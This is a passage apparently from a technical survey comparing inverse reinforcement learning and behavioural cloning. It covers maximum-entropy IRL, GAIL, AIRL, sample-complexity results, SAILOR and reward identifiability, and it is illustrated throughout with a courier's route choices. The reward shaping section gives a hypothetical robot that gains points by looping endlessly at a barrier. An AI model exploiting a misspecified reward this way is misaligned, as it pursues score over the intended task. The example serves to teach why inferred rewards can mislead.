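In the small town, each kilometre costs 1 and the hill initially costs nothing. The flat road then has a reward of −2 and the hilly road −1, so the formula gives the flat road a probability of 27% and the hilly road 73%. The real courier climbs the hill on only 25% of mornings, so the learner raises the cost of the hill. At a cost of 1, the two roads are equally likely. At 2, the flat road's probability is 73%, and at about 2.10 it reaches 75%, matching the courier's actual choices, and the loop stops.

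The starting assumption that a kilometre costs 1 was arbitrary, though. The recordings determine only the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{flat})}{P(\text{hilly})}=\exp(r_{\text{flat}}-r_{\text{hilly}})=3,\qquad r_{\text{flat}}-r_{\text{hilly}}=\ln 3\approx 1.10.$$

That is one equation with two unknowns. Any pair of costs fits, provided the hill costs 1.10 more than a kilometre does:

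| Cost per kilometre | Cost of the hill | Reward, flat road | Reward, hilly road | Probability of flat road |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00 | 2.10 | −2.00 | −3.10 | 75% |
| 0.10 | 1.20 | −0.20 | −1.30 | 75% |
| −0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 75% |

In the last row, distance has a negative cost, meaning that the courier enjoys it. The learner reaches this answer if it starts with both costs at zero and adjusts them at the same rate. With zero costs, it predicts an even split between the routes, which would average 1.5 km. The courier's trips average 1.75 km, so the first adjustment rewards extra distance. Engineers can exclude this answer by forbidding negative costs, as the Google Maps team does, but the first two rows remain, along with every combination of costs between them. Recording the same choice on another thousand mornings would only measure the 75% more precisely. Recording trips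 with a different balance of distance and climbing would help, and those are also the trips for which the fitted rewards predict different choices.

A real city has far too many routes to list. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the destination, calculating at each junction the combined weight of all the routes that lead on from there. These weights give the probability of each turn. A second pass follows those probabilities forwards from the start and counts how often the predicted driver uses each road. Both passes need a map, or more generally the dynamics. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the 2008 method also multiplies in the probability of each outcome, which is only an approximation. Later methods mostly apply the soft choice to each action:

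$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big).$$

*Q* is the value of taking action *a* and then following the soft policy, and *V* is the normalizing term that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Predictions depend on whether the model assigns probabilities to whole routes or to individual actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. The formula for whole routes gives each a probability of one third. An older approach, which compared actions by the value of the best route available after each one, gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. But the whole-route formula is sensitive to how the map is drawn. If a mapmaker recorded the courier's flat road as two parallel lanes, each with the same reward as before, the road's predicted share would rise from 75% to 86%, although the courier's preferences had not changed.

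Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to the Pittsburgh taxi recordings, using 22 features of roads and turns, and tested it on 7,403 trips held out from training. They gave each method the start and destination and checked how often at least 90% of the predicted route, by distance, matched the driver's. Predicting the fastest route succeeded on 43.1% of trips, maximum margin planning (a relative of Abbeel and Ng's method) on 46.6%, the action-based model on 50.4%, and the maximum-entropy model on 53.0%. The comparison did not include behavioural cloning, but it showed that inferring the drivers' costs clearly helped and that the exact rule for soft choice made a smaller difference.

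The Google Maps team found something similar on a network with about 200 million states. Their hybrid method uses soft choices for the first few steps of a route and an ordinary shortest-path search for the rest, which saves a lot of computation. Worldwide, it matched drivers' routes exactly on 49.6% of trips, compared with 42.8% for a hand-designed score combining travel time and penalties. In a smaller set of cities, replacing a simple weighted sum with the richest reward model they tried raised the maximum-entropy method's exact-match rate from 45.2% to 50.1%. The hybrid method did only slightly better with the same reward model, at 50.3%.

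The reward itself is useful here because Google can calculate every road's score once, store the scores, and run a fast route search whenever someone asks for directions. A learned policy would have to run at every step of every requested route.

### GAIL: matching behaviour and discarding the reward

A walking robot usually has no equivalent of the road map. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents adversarial methods as the alternative when the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities. The best known is GAIL, which Ho and Ermon derived in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) by working out what policy the full inverse procedure would produce.

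Their answer uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Ho and Ermon proved that if the learner may choose any reward function, with no penalty for complicated ones, planning with the inferred reward gives a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The rewards correct mismatches by rising where the learner visits less often than the expert and falling where it visits more often. If the aim is only to imitate, the learner can match the visits directly without settling on a final reward function. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching is a special case in which the reward has to be a weighted sum of a few features and only those features have to match.

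Exact matching would be a mistake with a small dataset, because the robot could never enter a state that the recordings happened to miss. GAIL relaxes the match by training a second network, the discriminator. It receives a state and an action and outputs *D*(*s*, *a*), the estimated probability that the pair came from the learner and not the expert. In each round, the robot acts in the environment, the discriminator trains on the new behaviour and the demonstrations, and the policy takes a small step towards behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the expert. Formally, the two networks look for a balance in

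$$\min_\pi\max_D\ \underset{\text{learner}}{\text{average}}\big(\log D\big)+\underset{\text{expert}}{\text{average}}\big(\log(1-D)\big)-\lambda H(\pi),$$

where the first average is over the learner's states and actions and the second over the expert's, *H* is the entropy of the learner's policy, and λ sets how much randomness the designers encourage.

This gives the learner a signal that cloning lacks. If the courier's robot drifts onto the verge and stays there, the discriminator soon learns to use time on the verge to tell the robot from the expert, and the policy update makes the actions that led there less likely. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't require the expert to label what the robot should do on the verge. However, the robot has to practise, and Ho and Ermon report that GAIL needed about as many trials as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward. The Google Maps team also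 cites evidence that this kind of training can be unstable.

When training succeeds, the robot behaves like the expert and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. A second robot trained from scratch on that output would get the same score for everything it did. GAIL therefore produces a policy, but its discriminator is useful mainly during training.

### AIRL: separating the reward from the road map

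Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, changes the discriminator so that a usable reward remains. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it the form

$$D=\frac{\exp f}{\exp f+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where *D* is now the probability that the expert produced the pair. The learner already has its own policy π, so it can insert π(*a* | *s*) directly and only has to learn *f*. At the end of training *D* is still ½ everywhere, but this now means that exp *f* equals π(*a* | *s*), so *f* is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities and varies from action to action.

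On its own, this isn't much of an improvement. For the courier at the fork, *f* would be ln 0.75, or −0.29, for bearing left and ln 0.25, or −1.39, for bearing right. The difference is 1.10 again, so the fit is perfect, but the scores are attached to turns rather than roads, so they would still favour bearing left when left led to a barrier. In general, an unrestricted *f* is the expert's advantage function, which measures how good each action is given where it leads in the training environment, and so depends on that environment's dynamics.

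Fu and colleagues therefore split *f* into two learned parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The next state is *s*′, *g* is meant to be the reward, and *h* is meant to capture how good a state is because of what can follow it. Adding a shaping term, which has the form γ*h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*), to a reward never changes which policy is best, because the value added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it. We can't tell from demonstrations how much shaping a reward contains, so without a separate term for it, some of it will end up in the reward. If *g* depends only on the state, it can't assign reward to turns.

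*g* equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the outcome of every action is certain, and a chain of shared predecessors links all the states. The constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but in a trip that ends on arrival, adding it to every road segment would make long routes look better or worse. The theorem also covers only each state's total score, not how much of the hilly road's score comes from its length and how much from its climb, which the learner would need to know to score a road it had never seen.

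In a toy environment with 16 states and random connections, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, while a version whose reward also depended on the action recovered the advantage instead. Fu and colleagues then compared AIRL with GAIL on four standard control tasks, using 50 demonstrations and the same environment for training and testing. The difference between GAIL and the action-dependent version of AIRL was negligible. On a simulated four-legged "ant", GAIL scored 1,359 and AIRL 1,239, while on a running "half-cheetah" GAIL scored 1,643 and AIRL 1,840. Inferring a reward therefore did little harm to performance when the environment stayed the same, but it also brought no clear benefit. The state-only version, whose reward should in theory be the reusable one, scored only 892 on the half-cheetah.

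### The inputs that cloning does without

A cloner could learn the courier's choice at the fork by counting. If the courier took the flat road on the left on 30 mornings and the hilly road on 10, the cloner would estimate a 75% chance of going left. It wouldn't need to know how long either road is, or even that both lead to the customer. The maximum-entropy learner reaches the same 75%, but it uses a map, a list of features and a theory of how couriers choose.

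| Method | Access to the environment | Main assumption about the expert | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | None | Some available policy resembles the expert's | Policy |
| Feature matching | Dynamics or a simulator, plus a planner | Reward is a weighted sum of known features | Set of policies |
| Maximum entropy | Known dynamics | Higher-reward routes are exponentially more probable | Reward |
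| GAIL | Many trials | The expert's pattern of visits is what matters | Policy |
| AIRL | Many trials | Soft choices and, for reuse, a reward that depends only on the state | Policy and reward |

The inferred rewards depend on how random the courier's choices are assumed to be. The formula fixes this randomness, but a more general version adjusts it by dividing all rewards by a constant β before taking the exponential. With β = 2, the same recordings imply that the roads' rewards differ by 2.20 instead of 1.10. A courier who cares a lot but chooses carelessly therefore looks the same as one who cares half as much and chooses more carefully. If the courier took the hill only on mornings when the flat road was jammed, this sensible decision would be modelled as random unless the features included traffic.

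Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have shown that when each action has only one possible outcome, fitting a reward by the entropy-based method is equivalent to behavioural cloning with the log loss, provided the cloner may choose only policies that are softly optimal for some reward in the learner's set. When outcomes are uncertain, the two are equivalent given unlimited data but can differ on a finite sample. The dynamics and the choice rule thus narrow the set of policies. This leaves the learner fewer wrong policies to eliminate if the expert's policy is in the narrower set, but if it isn't, a cloner with a broader set may copy the expert better.

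The equivalence also holds in the other direction. Under mild conditions, cloning is the same as inferring a reward from a set in which each reward is β times the logarithm of a policy's action probabilities. For the courier, with β = 1, this reward is −0.29 for bearing left and −1.39 for bearing right, the same scores an unrestricted *f* would give those turns. A learner can therefore produce a reward function that explains every demonstration but contains no more information about the courier's purpose than a cloned policy does.

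## When an inferred reward saves demonstrations

Any cloned policy can be rewritten as a reward that fits the same demonstrations, so inferring a reward doesn't by itself reduce the number of demonstrations a learner needs. The saving has to come from considering a narrower set of candidate rewards, or from what the learner knows or finds out about the environment. Most experiments provide both, which makes it hard to tell how much modelling the task's purpose contributed.

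### Skill and luck in the recordings

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compared two ways of fitting a reward. The first picks the reward whose softly optimal policy gives the recorded actions the highest probability. This is cloning with the log loss, restricted to policies that are softly optimal for some reward in the set. The second is the min-max form of entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning, the basis for the later maximum-entropy methods and GAIL. It picks the reward under which the expert comes closest to the best achievable total, which includes a bonus for randomness.

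The two are nearly the same calculation. With the randomness constant β put back in, the soft choice rule from the maximum-entropy method is

$$\beta\log\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]-V(s_t).$$

Here *V*(*s*) is the best total, bonus included, that the learner can expect from state *s* onwards. Now flip the signs and add up the steps of one demonstration. If every trip starts in the same place, most of the *V* terms cancel in pairs, leaving

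$$-\beta\sum_t\log\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t)=\Big[V(s_1)-\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\sum_t\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

The left side is the cloner's log loss times β. The term in square brackets is the reward learner's loss, which is the expert's shortfall. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse each next state turned out than the expert could have expected when choosing the action.

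Because of this sum, the two methods are equivalent on finite data only when outcomes are certain. When outcomes vary, good and bad luck cancel out on average, but thirty recordings can easily contain more good luck than bad.

Suppose the courier's hilly road has a level crossing that is closed on half of all mornings. The rest of the trip is worth −1 if the crossing is open and −3 if it is closed, so −2 on average. If the courier took the hill on ten recorded mornings and found the crossing open on seven, the luck terms average 0.4. Because the min-max learner fits the courier's recorded totals, which include less waiting than it would predict, it overestimates how much the courier minds waiting. The likelihood learner avoids this error because it scores only the courier's choices.

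That seems to favour the likelihood version, but its loss can be harder to minimise. The min-max loss is convex in the reward, so a learner that keeps adjusting the reward to lower the loss will reach the best fit. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the likelihood loss generally isn't convex, and the learner can get stuck at a worse fit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical here, even for problems small enough to write out as a table.

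### Five weights or 7,500 probabilities

Since the reward learner works with the dynamics and the cloner doesn't, one might expect the reward learner to have much better guarantees. Until recently it had worse ones: its error bounds fell with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving the error took four times as many. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a faster rate for rewards that are weighted sums of *d* features. If some such reward really does produce the expert's behaviour and outcomes are certain, the error is of order

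$$\frac{d}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of demonstrations, so twice as many demonstrations halve it. The error here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's distribution over whole trajectories and the learner's. This is the average difference between the log probabilities that the two policies give to one of the expert's trips. They also proved that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate in this setting, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

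But cloning has the same rate. Foster, Block and Misra's analysis gives an error of order *d*/*n* for a log-linear policy with *d* features, where each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of those features. The methods differ in how large *d* must be for the class to contain the expert.

In a town laid out as a grid of 50 by 50 cells, with four possible moves in each, a policy table has 10,000 entries. The four probabilities in each cell sum to 1, so only 7,500 entries are free. Suppose the courier's reward has five weights, one each for a cell's surface, slope, traffic and shade, and one for a fixed penalty per step. Classical large-sample theory puts the average KL divergence between the courier's trips and the robot's at about *d*/2*n*, where *d* is the number of free parameters and *n* is the number of recorded trips. With five weights and 100 trips,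 that is 0.025, so no event on a trip, such as a late arrival, differs in probability between courier and robot by more than about 11 percentage points. By the same formula, a cloner that learned each cell's probabilities separately would need 150,000 trips for the same divergence.

The comparison is unfair to cloning because nobody would clone with a table. A neural network would need far fewer trips, since it generalizes across similar cells. However, the right move in a cell depends on the terrain all the way to the customer, so two cells that look alike may need different moves. The reward learner uses a planner to account for that terrain and only has to learn the five weights from the recordings.

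The opposite case is just as easy to construct. A courier who follows the blue signs has a log-linear policy with one feature, whether a turn follows a sign. Possibly no combination of surface, slope, traffic, shade and distance reproduces this behaviour, and then the reward learner's error cannot fall below a certain level, however many demonstrations it gets. Leaving computation aside, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that reward inference is preferable when a low-dimensional reward explains the expert and the policy is hard to describe directly. Cloning is preferable when the policy is simple and no reward in the set produces it.

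*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a robotics survey, had offered a similar rule of thumb, which is to ask whether the reward or the policy describes the behaviour more simply. Its example of a task with a simple reward is choosing footholds for a four-legged robot, where a learned reward carried over to different terrain. In manipulation, by contrast, a learner can often learn the demonstrated movements without any reward.

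The stage at which the simple reward enters the calculation also matters. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) reconstruct a reward by least squares from an estimate of the expert's policy. This picks out a single reward from the many that fit, but their error bounds depend on the complexity of the policy class. If the policy class is the full grid table, a learner that estimates the policy first must use demonstrations to estimate 7,500 probabilities before it fits the reward's five weights.

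Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reach a similar condition for a learner that infers a reward adversarially, as GAIL does, while learning a model of the dynamics from trials. When the expert's choices are random, the number of demonstrations that guarantees a loss of at most ε grows with

$$\frac{\sigma^2\log|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for the reward learner},\qquad \frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for the cloner}.$$

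|ℛ| is the number of candidate rewards, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and σ² is the variance of the total reward, which lies between 0 and 1. With a thousand rewards and 10<sup>18</sup> policies, the reward learner needs a sixth as many demonstrations. In the extreme case of a single candidate reward, it needs none, and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

This ranking can reverse when the expert always does the same thing in a given state but the environment is unpredictable. The cloner's requirement then drops to log|Π|/ε, while the reward learner's still grows with 1/ε². With the same numbers of candidates and a variance of 0.06, the two requirements cross at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, and the cloner's is lower for any stricter target. The cloner only has to learn which way the courier turns at the level crossing, while the reward learner also has to estimate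 from the recordings how often the courier ends up waiting there. These requirements are upper bounds, so either method may need fewer demonstrations in practice.

### What a map is worth without a reward

A reward learner with a planner also has the dynamics, which help even a learner that infers no reward. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured this benefit in a setting where each step can earn up to one point and the expert may follow a different rule at every step. Both features keep the error growing with the square of the horizon, as the previous analysis of cloning would suggest.

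They proved that when the learner doesn't know the dynamics and the expert is deterministic, cloning loses at most about |*S*|*T*²/*n* points, where |*S*| is the number of states. No method can do better in the worst case. Even a learner that can query the expert throughout *n* episodes, as DAgger does, faces the same limit, because in the hardest environments it can't recover from a mistake.

When the learner knows the dynamics, the loss falls to about |*S*|*T*<sup>3/2</sup>/*n*, a tenfold reduction for a trip of 100 steps if the constants are similar. The algorithm that achieves this, MIMIC-MD, splits the demonstrations in half. In states that appear in the first half, the learner copies the expert's action. In the other states, it uses the dynamics to choose actions. It tries to match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action in the second half, counting only trips that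 have passed through a state missing from the first half. In the driving example, the learner works out how to get back to where the courier would be, without inferring what the courier wants.

A follow-up paper by Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) comes closer to isolating the value of purpose. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* adds the assumption that the expert's policy is the best possible one for the true reward. This assumption doesn't improve the worst-case rate unless the learner knows the dynamics, meaning what its actions lead to. When it does, the assumption can help a great deal. For problems with three states and a reward only at the end, the paper gives an algorithm whose loss is of order 1/*n* regardless of the horizon *T*. If the expert might be suboptimal, no algorithm can reliably achieve a loss as low as √*T*/*n*.

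The three-state environment is very small and was designed as a worst case, but the same dependence on dynamics appears in a more practical guarantee. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the reward used to judge the robot belongs to the learner's set, the robot's loss is at most twice the largest error in estimating the expert's average total for any reward in the set, plus a small term from the randomness bonus. The robot doesn't have to match the courier's steering exactly, as long as its trips involve about the same distance, climbing and other features that affect the reward.

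The reward learner avoids the exponential growth in error that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for smooth policies with continuous actions, mainly because it has access to the vehicle's dynamics. The list of rewards also helps, because it identifies which discrepancies the learner can ignore.

### Matching where the expert goes

By 2019, adversarial methods such as GAIL and AIRL were outperforming cloning by wide margins on simulated robots, particularly with only a few demonstrations. Yet both approaches would recover the expert's policy exactly if they succeeded completely. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) argues that adversarial methods did better because they match the states the expert visits as well as the expert's actions, while cloning matches only the actions in those states.

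Another possible explanation to rule out was that AIRL's advantage over cloning came from the divergence it minimises. Cloning minimises the forward divergence, which heavily penalises a policy for giving low probability to anything the expert did, so it tends to produce policies that spread over all of the expert's behaviours. AIRL minimises the reverse divergence, which favours concentrating on the expert's most common behaviours.

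To separate the two, Ghasemipour and colleagues built a variant of AIRL called FAIRL that minimises the forward divergence over states and actions together. Writing ρ for how often a policy visits states and takes actions in them, and *E* for the expert, we can split its objective in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_E(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_E(s)\,\|\,\rho_\pi(s)\big)+\underset{s\sim\rho_E}{\text{average}}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

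The second term is the cloning objective, so FAIRL is cloning plus a penalty for visiting the wrong states. If it performed as badly as cloning, the direction of the divergence would be the cause.

They trained each method on 4, 16 or 32 trajectories in four simulated tasks, with three random seeds. The scores below are for policies that always take their most probable action.

| Method | Trajectories | Half-cheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
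|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloning | 4 | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL | 4 | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL | 4 | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| Cloning | 32 | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| AIRL | 32 | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| FAIRL | 32 | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| DAgger | 32 | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

FAIRL did about as well as AIRL, so the direction of the divergence can't explain much of the gap. DAgger's results matter more for the question of purpose, because it infers no reward yet scored slightly higher than both adversarial methods on every task. The learner evidently needed to find out what to do in the states it reached, and it could learn this from either a reward or an expert's labels.

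The size of the gap is somewhat suspect. The experimenters kept only one step in every twenty from each trajectory, a standard protocol that the original tests of GAIL and AIRL also used. This makes the tasks harder, but it also discards 95% of the actions the cloner could have learned from, while the trajectory count stays at four. The adversarial learners lost the same steps but could compensate by practising the task. Cloning also got worse on the walker task when it received more data, with its score falling from 1,804 with 4 trajectories to 656 with 16, which suggests a problem with the baseline. The ranking is probably right, but the figure of four trajectories exaggerates how few demonstrations a method needs relative to cloning.

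State matching and reward inference are two descriptions of one procedure when the reward is unrestricted, so evidence for one doesn't count against the other. Ho and Ermon showed that inferring such a reward and planning with it produces exactly the expert's pattern of visits. The two differ when the designers restrict the reward, say to five features, because the learner then has to match only the expert's totals for those features and can generalise over everything else. The discriminators in these experiments were general-purpose networks with no such restriction, so the experiments don't test the simple-reward condition, and their large gains on simulated robots are not evidence for it.

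Matching visited states alone does not guarantee good imitation. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that two different policies can visit the same states equally often. For example, a courier who circles a block clockwise passes every house as often as one who circles it anticlockwise, but if the street is one-way, only one direction is allowed. GAIL and AIRL avoid this problem by matching actions as well as states.

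Li and colleagues also tested adversarial methods with and without a learned model of the dynamics. They gave each method 64 expert trajectories and averaged its scores over three seeds.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,451 |
| Walker | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 5,816 |

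On the humanoid, which has the most joints to coordinate, GAIL reached about a quarter of the expert's score, while the method with a dynamics model reached almost all of it. Both methods learn a reward from the differences between the learner's behaviour and the expert's. They differ in other details too, but much of the improvement probably came from predicting the consequences of actions better.

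### SAILOR and the 200-demonstration baseline

Many of these comparisons used a fairly plain cloner. Diffusion policies, now a standard choice for robot arms, are harder to beat. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward learner against them on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a door or placing a cereal box in the correct bin. The robots received camera images and the position and orientation of their gripper.

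SAILOR starts with a diffusion policy cloned from the demonstrations. It runs this policy in the environment, then uses the policy's attempts and the demonstrations to train three more components. A world model predicts what will follow from an action. A reward model gives a predicted state a higher score the more it resembles the expert's states rather than the learner's, and a critic estimates the reward that will follow after a short plan ends. When the robot acts, the cloned policy proposes the next eight actions. A planner tries 256 random corrections inside the world model, favours the ones that score best, and repeats this six times. The robot carries out only the first action of the corrected plan before planning again.

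SAILOR therefore relies mostly on the cloned policy and uses the reward to correct it. Periodically, it also uses its planner to relabel recent attempts with better actions and trains the cloned policy on those. This is essentially DAgger with the planner in place of the human expert.

The number of demonstrations ranged from 1 to 100, depending on the task. SAILOR had a higher success rate than a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations on every task and at every dataset size, and the gap was particularly large when demonstrations were few. Jain and colleagues then gave the diffusion policies up to 200 demonstrations on some of the harder tasks, five to ten times as many as SAILOR received. The diffusion policies' performance levelled off after about 100 demonstrations and stayed below SAILOR's.

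This is good evidence that a learner can replace demonstrations with something else, even when the cloner is strong, but the replacement includes a lot of practice. For the cereal task, SAILOR was given 500,000 steps, and an attempt lasts at most 150 steps, so the robot made at least 3,300 attempts on top of 20 to 30 demonstrations. If each attempt took ten seconds on a physical robot, including putting the box back, that would be more than nine hours of practice. Collecting another 170 demonstrations might well take less time, although on this task they apparently wouldn't have been enough.

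The experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the reward. One comparison suggests that the reward alone wasn't enough. A second learner trained a reward model with the same loss but used it to update the diffusion policy directly, without a world model, and it couldn't match SAILOR even with five times as many trials. The experiment didn't compare SAILOR with a diffusion policy that gets human corrections in the states it reaches. That comparison would show whether inferring a reward has any advantage over asking a human for corrections, besides saving human effort.

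Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's paper is purely theoretical, and none of these robot experiments tested their condition directly. A direct test would vary how simple the reward is while keeping the policy equally complicated. The closest evidence is Piot and colleagues' older finding that the value of estimating a reward depends heavily on the kind of reward the expert is pursuing. That fits the condition, though their reward learners received the dynamics and so needed no practice.

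### Paying in trials

A simple reward does little to reduce the number of trials the learner needs. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the learner uses demonstrations mostly to estimate the reward and trials to learn the dynamics, and it needs more trials when the dynamics are more complex. The courier's robot might learn its five weights from 100 recordings and still need weeks of driving if it has no map.

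The usual training loop makes this worse, because finding a good policy for each new reward can mean searching the whole environment for behaviour the expert never showed. In the worst case, the number of trials grows exponentially with the horizon. For example, a robot choosing at random has no realistic chance of getting a hundred binary choices right in a row.

For imitation, most of that search is unnecessary. Jain and colleagues draw on work by Swamy and colleagues (2023), who argued that the learner only has to do about as well as the expert and can ignore policies that would beat the expert under the current candidate reward. Algorithms for this easier problem avoid the exponential search. The demonstrations show where good behaviour leads, so a robot could begin some practice runs halfway along the courier's route instead of discovering by chance how to get there, provided a person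 or a simulator can put it there.

A related remedy, from Ren and colleagues (2024) among others, is to train the world model on a mixture of the expert's data and the learner's own. The model may be inaccurate for most of the environment, but it is accurate near the states that the expert and the learner visit, which is enough to judge whether the learner's policy will work. SAILOR takes half of each training batch from the demonstrations and half from its own attempts. When Jain and colleagues tested this choice, the mixture improved early performance on one task and final performance on another. In their tests, it also helped to spend about a fifth of the trials watching the cloned policy before starting to plan.

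These remedies reduce the practice needed, but SAILOR still used 100,000 to 500,000 steps per task after applying them. Whether saving demonstrations justifies that much practice depends on how long each trial takes and how much harm it could do. In a simulator, SAILOR's full training took 36 hours on one graphics card, whereas a learner that practises on real patients or in real traffic may cause serious harm with its first mistake.

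### Text, where the dynamics are free

With language models, the learner needs no trials to learn the dynamics, because appending a token to a text has exactly one outcome. In this setting, fitting a reward and cloning with the log loss also coincide on finite data, provided the reward learner evaluates itself on the same prompts as the demonstrations. A reward flexible enough to represent any policy would therefore save no demonstrations.

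Yet next-token prediction alone has not been enough. Jain and colleagues point out that developers later added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learned from people's judgements guides further training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood: The Value of Reinforcement Learning in Fine-Tuning* (2025) raises the question of what learning a reward adds if every method ends at maximum likelihood.

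Inferring a reward may save demonstrations when the reward is simple, at least for some tasks. Jain and colleagues describe inferring a reward as learning a verifier, which judges outputs, whereas cloning learns only a generator, which produces them. Suppose the task is to find the prime factors of a large number. From twenty worked examples, a learner might infer the short rule that the factors must be prime and multiply to the given number. A policy that produced the factors directly would have to be very complicated, and twenty examples would be far too few to determine it. With the rule, the learner can score many of its own attempts and keep the best, using more computation instead of more demonstrations.

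For other tasks, a verifier may be no simpler than a generator. To judge whether a paragraph could pass for a particular novelist's work, a learner has to know nearly as much about her style as it would to write the paragraph. We should expect an inferred reward to save few or no demonstrations on such tasks, and the equivalence implies that a sufficiently flexible reward model would just reproduce what cloning had learned.

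The success of human feedback is weaker evidence for this argument than it may appear, because the reward model usually learns from people's comparisons between answers, and the cloner never received that data. To show that the reward itself saves demonstrations, an experimenter would have to infer it from the same demonstrations that the cloner uses and give the cloner a comparable amount of computation.

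The learner also can't know the dynamics in advance when another person is replying. In a conversation, the next state includes the user's reply, and the same message can get thanks from one person and a complaint from another. The recordings then partly reflect luck, as they did at the level crossing, and a learner needs a model of the people it is talking to in order to plan beyond its own next message.

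## Using an inferred reward in new conditions

One reason to infer a reward is to need fewer demonstrations. The other is that the reward may still apply in places where nobody has recorded the expert.

Suppose the courier's company expands into a second town, where the flat road is 4 km long and the hilly road is 1 km, with the same climb as before. In the first town the roads were 2 km and 1 km, and the courier took the flat one on 75% of mornings. Two pairs of penalties fitted that record equally well, but they disagree about the second town:

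| Cost per kilometre | Cost of the hill | Flat road, first town | Flat road, second town |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00 | 2.10 | 75% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 1.20 | 75% | 71% |

In the first town, the choice depends only on how much the penalty for the hill exceeds the penalty for one extra kilometre. Raising both penalties by 1 makes both roads worse by 2, so the courier's choices stay the same. In the second town, the same change makes the flat road worse by 4 and the hilly road worse by only 2.

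A reward is identifiable if unlimited demonstrations could single it out. The courier's reward isn't identifiable, even though we have assumed we know exactly how the courier turns rewards into choices. An unknown bias in those choices would make the reward even more ambiguous.

A cloner would still take the flat road on 75% of mornings. If the second pair of penalties is the true one, this behaviour is nearly right in the new town, and a robot that had inferred the first pair would do much worse. So a reward learner can perform worse than a cloner in new conditions even when its reward fits the demonstrations perfectly.

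### Reward shaping

The courier's two penalties hide a much larger ambiguity, because a general reward function can score every turn at every junction separately. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out its exact size in 2021, in a result restated by Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Take an expert who chooses softly, with randomness β, and pick any number *v*(*s*) for each state. Then the reward

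$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

explains the expert's policy perfectly, and *v* is the value function that goes with it. Setting *v* to zero everywhere gives the cloned policy rewritten as a reward. On a grid of 100 cells with four possible moves in each, a reward has 400 entries, and perfect knowledge of the policy still leaves 100 numbers free.

The terms in *v* are a form of reward shaping, the adjustment that AIRL tries to separate from the reward. They cancel along any route, but only on the map for which they were calculated. Suppose an inferred reward gives the courier's robot 5 points for bearing left at the fork, because that turn leads to the church, and takes 5 points away when it leaves the church. On the old map, the robot gains 5 points and loses them again on every trip along the flat road. Then the council puts a barrier between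 the fork and the church. The robot bears left, collects 5 points, turns round at the barrier and comes back to the fork to collect 5 more. Its best plan is to repeat this forever, as long as each detour loses it less than 5 points.

The bonus would have been harmless if the robot had received it for reaching the church instead of for making the turn. But when every turn has only one outcome, the demonstrations fit both versions equally well.

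### Recording the courier in both towns

The simplest remedy is to record the courier in the second town as well. Suppose the courier takes the flat road there on 40% of mornings. The two sets of recordings then give

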